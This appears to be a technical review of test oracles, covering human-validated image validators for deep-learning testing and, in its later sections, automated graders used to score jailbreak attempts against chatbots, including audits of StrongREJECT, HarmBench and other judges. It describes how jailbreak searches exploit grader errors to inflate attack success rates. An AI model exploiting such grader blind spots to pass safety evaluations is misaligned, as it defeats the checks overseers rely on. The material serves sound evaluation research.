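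A validator can do better if it compares the altered image with its seed and learns from human verdicts. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, describe a tool of this kind called HiL-TV. It calculates 13 measures for each pair of images, including differences between pixels, similarity of texture and reconstruction error. A simple classifier then uses the 13 numbers to predict whether the altered image is valid. It learns through a loop:

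1. People label a small share of the pairs, and the classifier trains on them.
2. The classifier predicts the rest. The tool accepts every prediction whose confidence reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.
3. A person labels a random batch of the pairs that remain.
4. The classifier trains again on all the verdicts so far, and the loop returns to step 2 until no pairs are left.

This approach is called active learning, because the tool asks for labels where the classifier is unsure.

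Ghobari and colleagues tested it on two datasets. The first came from a company that inspects photographs of power equipment for defects. The company had added artificial rain, fog and snow to photographs from South Korea to see whether its system would work in Canada. Two trained labellers rejected distorted images, and the company's experts then checked that the rest still showed every original defect and no new ones. The second dataset consisted of CIFAR-10 pictures that Hu and colleagues had asked people to label as "car" or "not car". An altered picture counted as valid if people gave it the same label as the original.

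In both datasets, a valid image therefore had to keep its label, and DAIV and SelfOracle don't check whether it does. The table shows the least human labelling that reached each of the company's two target accuracies. The last column excludes the pairs that people labelled, which the experiment counted as correct.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
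| Power equipment, 6,493 pairs | 96% | 19.5% | 95% |
| Power equipment | 99% | 43.0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,574 pairs | 96% | 48.8% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 94% |

The company was willing to label up to 40% of the images by hand to reach 96% accuracy, and up to 60% to reach 99%. The tool met both limits on the company's own data but neither on CIFAR-10, where reaching 99% meant labelling about 1,290 of the 1,574 pairs. Accepting every CIFAR-10 pair would have given 81% accuracy.

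Ghobari and colleagues also compared HiL-TV with validators that use one measure each, allowing people to label 25%, 50% or 75% of the images. HiL-TV's accuracy averaged 97%. Without the loop, using all 13 measures improved average accuracy by 15% over reconstruction error alone, and the loop added another 7.5%. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with validity (0.02 and −0.09 on the two datasets). The researchers used the same autoencoder design for both datasets and think a better-suited one might have helped on the power-equipment images.

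These accuracies are probably a little optimistic. The experiment simulated the person in the loop by looking up existing labels, which left out human error. The researchers had also removed about 13% of the power-equipment images because the two labellers disagreed, and those were presumably among the hardest. The tool also uses its confident predictions as training data in the next round and never rechecks them, so an early mistake can spread.

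### What to calibrate, and on which images

A tester should measure separately how often the validator rejects valid images and how often it accepts invalid ones. Ordinary images are enough for a first estimate of false rejections, but the autoencoder should not have trained on them, because it may reconstruct its training images unusually well. Very low rates are hard to check. With SelfOracle's target of 0.01%, the 10,000 MNIST test images should produce about one false rejection, so the cut-off depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve's far tail.

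The more important calibration set consists of generated images that people have judged. These should come from the same search tool, dataset and network as the real test, because changing any of them can greatly change how a validator behaves. DAIV rejected 94% of DeepXplore's brightened or darkened digits for one MNIST network and less than 1% for another. The set should also include valid images that look unusual, such as noisy digits or digits in new colours, because a familiarity filter is most likely to discard these.

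The tester can choose the cut-off on one half of the judged images and measure both error rates on the other half. The tester should then compare the result with accepting everything, which beat both validators in Riccio and Tonella's study. If no cut-off does better, the filter may still help decide which images people look at first, but it should not delete any.

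## Restricting the search to plausible inputs

A validator judges each image after a search has produced it. Testers can also make the search less likely to produce implausible images. Very few of the possible arrays of 3,072 numbers look like a house number, so a search that changes the array directly can easily produce images nobody recognises. A search can instead change a smaller set of quantities, chosen so that most of their values give a plausible picture.

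These quantities can come from a human-written model of the input, such as the curves of a drawn digit, or from an image generator's latent code.

### Moving the points of a drawn digit

DeepJanus, described in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), mutates an input by altering a manually designed model of it. The tool converts a handwritten digit into Bézier curves, smooth lines whose shape depends on a few control points. It then moves one randomly chosen point and turns the curves back into an image. Moving a point bends a stroke, so the result still looks like handwriting. A related tool, DeepHyperion, also alters a model of the input.

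DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar digit images in which the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. Its first score rewards pairs whose images are close together but unlike the pairs already found. Its second score is based on the product of the classifier's margins for the two images. A margin is the classifier's confidence in the expected digit minus its highest confidence in any other, so the product is negative when the classifier gets exactly one image wrong. Staying close to a correctly classified image makes the failing image more likely to be valid. But the two images may lie on opposite sides of the point where a 5 becomes a 6, where a good classifier should change its answer.

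The researchers ran DeepJanus on two classifiers of the same design, one with 99.11% accuracy and one deliberately trained badly, with 84.34%. They then asked people to label 90 failing images from each, one person per image. People recognised the seed's digit in 82 of the weak classifier's images but only 69 of the good one's. They were also less sure of these answers for the good classifier, averaging 0.46 on a confidence scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the weak one. As with attacks on robust networks, the better system had a larger share of doubtful failures. The survey offered only the ten digits as answers, so anyone who saw no digit had to guess, and a few images may count as recognised by luck.

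Riccio and Tonella also used control points to draw roads for testing lane-keeping software in a simulator. Their rules kept each road inside a square and stopped it from crossing itself, but did not limit how sharply it could bend. American design guidelines recommend a bend radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Of the 142 roads on which the well-trained car left its lane, 141 had a tighter bend than that. For a poorly trained car, 173 of 229 roads did. Adding the minimum radius to the search's rules would have prevented most of these invalid tests. Some real roads may break the guideline, though, and if the specification includes them, failures on them should count.

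### Searching a generator's codes

Writing a similar model for photographs of pizza would be very difficult, but an image generator can learn one from examples. Sinvad starts from a real image and searches the codes of a variational autoencoder. Feature Perturbations uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

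Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, put autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models into the same search. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. For a house number 5, the search works like this:

1. Represent each candidate as a code z, a list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture. Start from a code whose picture the classifier labels 5.
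2. Make 25 mutated copies using

   z′ = z + δ · ε,

   where δ is the step size and ε contains a separate random number, drawn from a standard bell curve, for each position in the code.
3. Generate the pictures and calculate the fitness of each one, which is the classifier's probability for 5 minus its highest probability for any other digit. Lower is better.
4. If any fitness is negative, report that picture as a failure and stop. Also stop after 250 rounds without a failure.
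5. Otherwise, keep the ten codes with the lowest fitness. Make 15 new ones by joining the first part of one kept code to the second part of another and mutating the result. Double δ if the best fitness has not changed since the last round, and otherwise return it to its starting value.
6. Move any number in a new code that lies outside the range seen during the generator's training back to the nearest limit. Return to step 3.

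For example, if the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.90 for 5 and 0.06 for 6, its fitness is 0.84. If later mutations change these to 0.41 and 0.45, the fitness is −0.04 and the search reports a failure.

### How a valid 5 becomes a valid 6

The fitness depends only on the classifier's probabilities, not on what the picture shows. When a mutation makes a 5 look more like a 6, an accurate classifier gives more probability to 6, so the fitness falls and the search keeps the code. The search therefore rewards changing the correct label as much as causing a misclassification. The more accurate the classifier, the more likely it is that changing the correct label is the easier of the two.

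Good generators make it easy to change one digit into another. Training an autoencoder encourages similar codes to produce similar pictures, so moving from the code of a 5 to the code of a 6 can close the digit's lower loop a little at a time. Most of the pictures along the way may be plausible digits, but at some point people start reading them as 6s.

Limiting the code to the range seen in training does not prevent this, because that range has to include codes for all ten digits. The search also has no perturbation budget, and its steps can keep doubling. The GANs and diffusion models that Maryam and colleagues tested have some extra protection, because they receive the intended class separately, as a label or text prompt that stays fixed during the search. But changes to the rest of the code can still produce a picture of something else.

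### What people saw in the failures

Maryam and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested the three types of generator on five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, ImageNet pictures of teddy bears, and ImageNet pictures of pizza. Each of the 15 combinations of generator and task started from 100 seeds, minus those the classifier already got wrong. 364 people judged the reported failures, two per image, by choosing a class or answering that the image did not belong to the task.

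The table gives the results for the larger of two starting step sizes. Each cell shows the number of reported failures, then how many of those both people found valid, then how many of the valid images still showed the seed's class.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
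| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

In total, there were 1,104 reported failures, of which 687 (62%) were valid and 363 (33%) were valid and kept their label. Most of the reported failures were therefore unreliable, even though the search was restricted to a generator's output. The share of genuine failures may be higher than 33%, because the classifier could also be wrong about an image whose label has changed, and because the 33% excludes images on whose validity the two people disagreed.

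The house numbers kept their labels least often, in only 27 of 244 failures. The search may not have caused all of these label changes. The seeds for the GANs and diffusion models were generated pictures, so their labels were the classes the researchers had requested. The search accepted a seed if the classifier under test agreed with that label, which is a weak check because the classifier might have been wrong too.

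The GAN produced the most label-preserving failures on the two digit tasks, and the diffusion model did on the other three. According to the paper's text, the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts in its table, 37 and 5, give a ratio of about seven. The autoencoder's high percentages on ImageNet come from very few images, because the classifier recognised only 14 of its teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas to begin with. Diffusion models are also slow. Generating one CIFAR-10 image took about 1.9 seconds, compared with less than 3 milliseconds for the other two types.

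The diffusion model's guidance scale controls how closely a picture follows the text prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 when they made the seeds but to only 1.4 during the search, when the prompt was the main thing keeping the picture in its class. A higher value during the search might have preserved more labels, though it would probably have made the pictures less varied.

They found no clear evidence that larger steps made the failures less valid or less likely to keep their label. With the larger step, the share of reported failures across the three generators that were valid and kept their label rose from 23% to 32% for handwritten digits, hardly changed for CIFAR-10, and fell from 20% to 11% for house numbers. A tester should therefore not assume that a larger step is harmless on a new task.

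### Keeping codes near the average

The most typical pictures tend to come from codes near the centre of a generator's range. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested whether moving codes towards their average, w̄, would produce better tests. The formula is

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w is the original code and ψ controls how much of its distance from the average remains. A value of 1 leaves the code unchanged, while 0.6 removes 40% of the distance. If one number in the code is 2.0 and its average is 0.5, setting ψ to 0.6 changes it to 1.4.

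They used this with Mimicry, a search that blends the code of one class with that of another class the classifier considers likely. It looks for the least blending that changes the classifier's answer. The danger of changing the correct label is especially obvious here, because the search is designed to move towards another class.

Two people reviewed 25 reported failures for each setting. They saw each image with its original class and answered yes or no to whether the image was a valid example of that class. The table shows how many images they accepted.

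| ψ | Handwritten digits | Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no change) | 11 (44%) | 23 (92%) | 13 (52%) |
| 0.9 | 12 (48%) | 24 (96%) | 13 (52%) |
| 0.8 | 16 (64%) | 25 (100%) | 16 (64%) |
| 0.7 | 14 (56%) | 25 (100%) | 15 (60%) |
| 0.6 | 20 (80%) | 24 (96%) | 17 (68%) |
| 0.5 | 17 (68%) | 25 (100%) | 16 (64%) |

The rise from 44% to 80% on handwritten digits is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But it amounts to only nine more accepted images out of 25, and 80% is the best result from five settings. The results for clothing and CIFAR-10 changed much less. Some movement towards the average seems to help on digits, but the results don't show that 0.6 is the best value.

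The question may also have made the raters too generous. Someone asked whether a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6 is a valid 5 might say yes, and might also have said yes if asked about a 6. Asking which digit the image shows, without naming the original class, would be a stricter test. The two raters settled disagreements by discussion, so the final counts do not show how often they initially disagreed.

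Moving codes towards the average made the accepted images more alike. With ψ at 0.6, the average visual difference between accepted handwritten digits, as measured automatically, fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried reducing ψ separately for each seed, only as far as necessary. This gave 15 accepted digits out of 25, fewer than with a fixed value of 0.6, but they were more varied, with an average difference of 0.252. It also needed 161 seeds instead of 455.

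### Penalising changes to the picture

HyNeA tries to preserve the label by penalising changes to the picture itself. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, describe how it first generates an image with a diffusion model, then trains a small extra network that steers the model towards a chosen wrong answer from the classifier. The training minimises

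(distance from the first image) + (loss for the target answer).

The first term discourages large changes but does not strictly limit them. The diffusion model does not change, so the altered image should still resemble the images the model normally produces.

People rated how realistic ImageNet pictures looked from HyNeA, Mimicry and GIFTbench, the diffusion version of the search by Maryam and colleagues. They also said whether the original object in each picture was present, absent or uncertain.

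| Method | Label preserved | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.388 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46.3% | 0.438 | 7.5% |

HyNeA did much better than the other two, but about a fifth of the answers still did not confirm the original label. The comparison was also small, with 20 pictures each from HyNeA and Mimicry and only four from GIFTbench. The pictures were split into two sets; 11 people judged one and 9 judged the other. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

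In the study by Maryam and colleagues, about two-thirds of the diffusion model's reported failures for teddy bears and pizza were valid and kept their label. GIFTbench's 46.3% for the same two classes comes from different classifiers, a different question and only four pictures. Such figures depend on the experiment, so a tester should be cautious about applying either to a new system.

### Why the average picture is the wrong one to check

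Even a generator that almost always preserves the label can produce many false failures, because testers use only the images that the classifier seems to get wrong. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images of house numbers, and 20 of them no longer match their reference labels. A classifier that reads those 20 correctly disagrees with the reference labels, so the search returns 20 false failures. If the classifier misreads 10% of the other 980 images, the search also returns 98 genuine failures. The generator preserved the label in 98% of its images, but only 83% of the reported failures are genuine. For a better classifier that misreads 1% of the 980, about 33% are genuine.

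*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between checking all the images and checking only the failures. It describes a tool that captions a photograph, changes details in the caption that should not affect the label, and generates a new picture from the edited caption. For example, the tool might change "a yellow bird on a twig" to "a blue bird on a twig". The generator also receives the outlines from the original photograph, which help keep objects in the same place.

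People judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures from DILLEMA (99.7%) had kept their label. But among 100 pictures that the classifier ResNet18 had got wrong, people judged only 82.7% to be valid. A tester who had checked only the random sample would have expected almost no false failures.

Selection cannot explain the whole gap. ResNet18 misclassified 53.29% of all the generated pictures. If 17.3% of the misclassified pictures were invalid, then at least 9% of all the pictures were invalid, and the random sample should have contained about 28 invalid pictures instead of one. But if only one picture in 300 was invalid, invalid pictures would have made up only about 0.6% of ResNet18's failures, even if it had misclassified all of them. Baresi and colleagues used two types of question, so people may have applied a stricter standard to the pictures that ResNet18 misclassified.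 The effect of selection could therefore be much smaller than 17 percentage points.

People need to check the validity of failures separately for each classifier. Baresi and colleagues had people judge only ResNet18's failures, of which 82.7% were valid. They then multiplied the average failure rate of three networks, 47.0%, by that share to get 38.9%. The invalid share could be larger for the more accurate ResNet152.

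An average over the whole picture can also hide the loss of one important object. DILLEMA's driving scenes kept the road in 98.9% of cases and the vehicles in every case on which the raters agreed, but they kept the pedestrians in only 11 of 13. The network under test made many more mistakes on pedestrians in the generated scenes than in the originals. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the generator may have removed the pedestrian while the reference label stayed the same.

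### What the search can no longer find

A search restricted to plausible inputs also misses failures on inputs that the model or generator cannot produce. DeepJanus can bend a stroke, but it cannot add the faint background noise that DLFuzz uses to fool digit classifiers. DeepJanus's simulated roads all have plain asphalt, two lanes of fixed width and clear daytime weather. A car that passes every such test could still fail in fog or at a junction.

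Learned generators have less obvious gaps. Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each generator on the classifier's training data to make the comparison fair. If that data contains no 7s with a bar through the stem, the classifier may misread them and the generator is unlikely to produce them, so the search will probably miss the weakness. Moving codes towards their average makes this worse, because unusual images are the first to disappear. A diffusion model with broader training can produce more kinds of image, but many of those images may fall outside the task. When Maryam and colleagues used one for handwritten digits, people accepted only 35 of its 87 failures as valid.

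In the face-recognition experiment by Weissl and colleagues, the classifier had to recognise features such as glasses or a smile. Mimicry changed its answer in only 1% of attempts, GIFTbench in 47% and HyNeA in 100%. Mimicry did poorly because its generator offered no way to request a face with a particular feature. A tester who used only Mimicry might have wrongly concluded that the classifier was almost perfectly robust.

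HyNeA's 100% is also an unreliable measure of the classifier's errors. HyNeA may have changed the classifier's answer for glasses by adding glasses to the face, in which case the new answer is correct. The human study covered only the ImageNet pictures, so the number of face images that kept their labels is unknown.

These limits matter most in security tests, because an attacker does not have to use the tester's generator. They matter less in reliability tests if the generator covers the conditions in which people will use the system. Testers can check this by collecting real images that the system has misread and seeing whether the generator can reproduce them. If an autoencoder turns a smudged 7 into a clean one, a search through its codes is unlikely to reveal how the classifier handles smudges.

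## Automated graders for free-text answers

A chatbot's answer is harder to check than a classifier's. The house-number network can only name one of ten digits, so the difficult step is deciding which digit an altered image shows. In a test of harmful compliance, the tester starts with a request that a chatbot should refuse, such as one for help with a crime, and searches for a wording, called a jailbreak, that makes the model help anyway. The tester already knows that the model should not help, so most of the difficulty is in judging its answer. The tester can't compare that answer with a single correct one, because a model can refuse or help in countless ways, and some answers do both.

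A grader therefore has to decide whether the answer counts as a failure. The grader is a model that takes the original request and the answer as input, whereas the checkers that Lan and colleagues used took the altered question. Using the original request also deals with some changes of meaning. If the search has turned a dangerous question into a harmless one, a helpful answer to the new question does not help with the old one, so a good grader will not flag it.

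Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success criterion s from the grader J. The criterion gives the verdict an expert would reach by applying the written policy, and the grader is an often "highly imperfect" substitute for it. In Barr and colleagues' terms, J is the test oracle and s is the ground truth. Studies calculate attack success rates from J, but readers want to know how often the answers meet s.

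### Refusal phrases, classifiers and rubrics

Early studies only checked whether the answer began with a refusal phrase, as Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. This rule counts any answer that doesn't open with something like "I'm sorry" as a success for the attacker, even if it is gibberish. Other studies reused filters for toxic language, which can flag an insult that offers no useful information and miss dangerous instructions written in a neutral tone.

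Most current graders are either general language models that follow written instructions, often a rubric with several questions, or classifiers trained on labelled answers. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, comes with a trained classifier.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, added a measure of whether the answer is useful. Their grader calculates

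score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer does not refuse and gets 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing. The ratings become 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 0.5. An answer that cheerfully agrees to help and then offers nothing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

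StrongREJECT has two versions. One gives the rubric to a general model, GPT-4o-mini in the original study. The other is a much smaller model that Souly and colleagues trained on about 15,000 answers labeled with the first version's scores.

To test both, they asked five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. The table compares several graders with these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

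| Grader | Average score minus human score | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| General model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.354 | 0.407 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 |
| StrongREJECT, trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 |

Graders that look only for refusals exaggerate success partly because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which was willing to answer without them. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 ordinary exam questions.

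In the wording that *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces, the rubric counts an answer with no specific helpful information as a refusal. Disclaimers usually make no difference, and a grader unsure whether to give 4 or 5 should give 5. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) still uses the rubric with GPT-4o-mini.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) rates separately whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. In most categories, the top rating on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that praises a crime without explaining how to commit it could therefore be a violation in this benchmark but score 0 on StrongREJECT. Maple, Yucel and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, partly, they say, because studies define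 success differently, from not refusing to fully achieving the harmful goal.

### Why searching magnifies a grader's errors

A grader that is accurate on single answers can still produce many false failures in a search. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, and the grader wrongly flags each harmless one with probability f. If the errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of N answers is

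1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

| False-flag rate f | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The last column is realistic, since one method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a test counts a request as a failure when the grader flags any answer to it, a perfectly safe model could appear to fail on nearly every request.

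These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent, which is the worst case for a given average error rate. Suppose instead that a grader flags every harmless answer to 1 request in 100 and no harmless answers to the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but drawing 100 answers per request would produce false failures on only 1% of requests. However, a search that uses the grader's scores to choose its next attempt can produce more false failures than random sampling, because it may favour answers that the grader misjudges.

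As with image classifiers, the safer the model, the larger the share of flagged answers that are likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives this share as

(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the share of answers that truly meet the criterion, ε is the false-flag rate, and ρ is the share of all answers that the grader flags. Consider a grader that catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, about 8% of the flagged answers are false. If only 0.3% are harmful, 77% are false.

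Programming tasks provide direct evidence that a search can exploit a checker's mistakes in the same way when the checker looks for correct programs instead of harmful answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write 50 programs for each task in one set and at least 200 for each task in another. They used the tasks' standard tests to accept or reject the programs, then a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, so the programs that eventually passed were more likely to be wrong. Weaker models also produced a larger share of these false passes, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms on three sets of tasks.

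In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems and likewise found that more were false when the search had needed more attempts. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated how many were false.

### A grader audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the largest human check of this kind in this report. The researchers tested five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The trained version of StrongREJECT scored every answer, and people labelled only answers that scored above 0.5.

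Labellers rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid for another 4,272 labels through a labelling company. When they reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

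Of the 6,642 answers, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The text swaps the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful answers instead of 22%. StrongREJECT had flagged all of these answers, so its precision on this collection is also 22%.

The researchers then tested four other graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used a subset of 2,746 answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack method, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The graders averaged 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to unaltered requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

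Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. For one model's answers, JailJudge gave a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack method, compared with 50% for guessing.

To see how these errors affect published results, the researchers multiplied each reported success rate by the grader's precision. In one comparison, the method that relied on repeated sampling had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected one. For example, a hypothetical method with a reported rate of 80% and a grader precision of 25% has a corrected rate of 20%, while one with a reported rate of 40% and a precision of 75% has a corrected rate of 30%.

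This correction is rough because precision is a share of flagged answers, while the success rate is a share of requests. If the grader flags five answers to one request, at least one may well be genuine even when most flags are false positives. Multiplying the success rate by precision can then lower it too far.

Agreement between graders did not solve the problem either. The researchers measured agreement as

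1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of graders that flag the answer. With four graders, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19, and an even split scores 0. For several requests, the graders were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers also picked out answers that three of the graders had all misjudged, and tested the fourth on them. For at least three of the four graders, accuracy dropped from between 51% and 59% on all the answers to between 17% and 30% on these. The graders evidently share blind spots, like networks that learn from the same data.

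### What "near chance" applies to

The audit supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. StrongREJECT had already wrongly graded every harmless answer in it as harmful, so the audit includes few of the plain refusals that any grader would recognise. Suppose a search produces 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are plain refusals. A grader that gets all the refusals right and only 55% of the rest would be 95.5% accurate overall, but little better than chance in an audit of the other 1,000.

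The filter also meant that nobody labelled the harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, so the audit can't estimate any grader's recall over all answers. Filtering also weakens the finding that answers did not become more harmful as the attacks progressed. The researchers point out that StrongREJECT had probably removed most of the refusals from the early stages, which would make the remaining early answers look unusually harmful.

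One proposed remedy, keeping only the 41 requests on which the graders did best, has a similar weakness. It raised the graders' average accuracy to 70%, but the researchers chose these requests using the same labels, so part of the improvement may be luck. A benchmark without the difficult requests would also no longer test the same range of harms.

Still, the audit matches a common situation, in which a search has produced answers that one grader flagged and the tester wants a second grader to confirm the flags. On this evidence, the second grader's verdict may be of very little use. However, all four graders date from 2024, and the audit did not test a current general model with a detailed rubric.

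### A second study with very different figures

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports much better results for one of the same graders, on 596 answers from HarmBench that three people had already labelled. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column shows the success rate that each grader would report for these answers.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged | Share flagged |
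|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |

The classifier missed only 7 harmful answers but wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless ones, or 16%. The three general models mostly made the opposite mistake, missing harmful answers. Multiplying each grader's rate by its precision lowers the classifier's rate to 44%, close to the human figure, but leaves the rate for Qwen2.5-7B at about 8%. Correcting that rate also requires recall.

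The low recall is weak evidence about general models as graders, because Gao used small, compressed models and a short, untuned prompt that asked for a one-word verdict. Mu found that a newer model with 27 billion parameters, given the StrongREJECT rubric, agreed with people on 89.5% of 400 answers.

### How both studies can be right

The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's study but at most 58% accurate in the two results above from the larger audit. Much of the difference probably comes from which answers were graded. Gao used a collection that HarmBench's developers had built to validate this classifier, and it was not restricted to answers that another grader had flagged.

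The choice of harmless answers could explain the whole gap only if it had a very large effect. If the HarmBench classifier still caught 97.4% of harmful answers, an accuracy of 58% on balanced data would mean it wrongly flagged about 81% of the harmless ones, compared with 16% in Gao's study. That is possible if it also misclassifies most of the answers that StrongREJECT misclassifies.

It cannot explain the 45%, though. Flagging every answer would give 50% on balanced data, so the classifier must also have missed at least 10% of the harmful answers. Perhaps the audit's labellers counted partial compliance with many caveats as harmful, while the classifier requires fuller compliance. The newer models may also write in ways that lead the classifier to misjudge their answers.

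Results from other collections are closer to Gao's. The HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate on Mu's 400 answers, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports accuracies of 82% and 90% for it in two settings.

Mu also used a second collection of 330 answers, all from one model and with no explicit refusals. One grader, a general model asked for a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on these, but a grader that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate, because only 73 of the answers were harmful. The general model's precision was 64.7%, which means that about 30 of the 85 answers it flagged were harmless.

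The two 2026 studies are therefore compatible. A good grader can be about 90% accurate on a mixed collection of answers and still be unreliable on the few that a long search selects.

### Measuring the grader on the test itself

A tester can't assume that a grader's published error rates will hold for new answers, because those rates depend on the answers being graded. Maple and colleagues compared their group of graders with human labels for 859 answers and found that it missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable answers. In the MLCommons benchmark, the graders flagged 18.65% of the answers given under attack. If those error rates had held there, the graders would have flagged at least 37.9%, even if none of the answers were violations.

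As with an image validator, the tester should therefore calibrate the grader on human-labelled answers from the same models, requests and attack methods as the real test. The tester should include some answers that the grader did not flag, and calculate precision separately for each model and method. Maple and colleagues found that human labels varied more between the tested models than between labellers, so adding models to the sample may be more useful than adding labellers.

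If the search draws many answers per request, the tester also needs a precise estimate of f, which takes far more than a hundred harmless answers. If people confirm that 3,000 independently drawn answers are harmless and the grader flags none of them, f is probably below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a search through 100 answers per request could produce false failures on nearly a tenth of the requests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each is genuine with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K is genuine is

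1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p at 22%, the probability is 22% for one flagged answer, 71% for five and 92% for ten. But the formula applies only if the model can produce a genuine failure on every request. If it never gives a harmful answer to a particular request, every flagged answer to that request is a false positive, however many are collected. The extra answers are most useful when people read them, because one confirmed failure is enough to show that the model can fail on that request.

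### Separate graders for searching and reporting

The grader that guides the search should not also calculate the final success rate. If it does, every grader error the search exploited counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about programs. If they had used the standard tests both to select the programs and to report the results, they would not have detected the wrong programs.

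Suppose a safe model produces 100 answers per request and the search grader wrongly flags 1% of them. As before, the search returns a flagged answer for 63% of requests. If a second grader wrongly confirms 5% of these flagged answers, the reported failure rate drops to about 3%. If the second grader tends to make the same errors as the search grader and confirms half of them, the rate is 32%.

The second grader therefore needs to make different mistakes from the first. Using one version of StrongREJECT for the search and the other for the report would be a poor choice, because one was trained on the other's scores. The search should also have no access to the second grader's verdicts. Maple and colleagues keep their grader's component models and prompts private so that developers cannot tune their systems to it.

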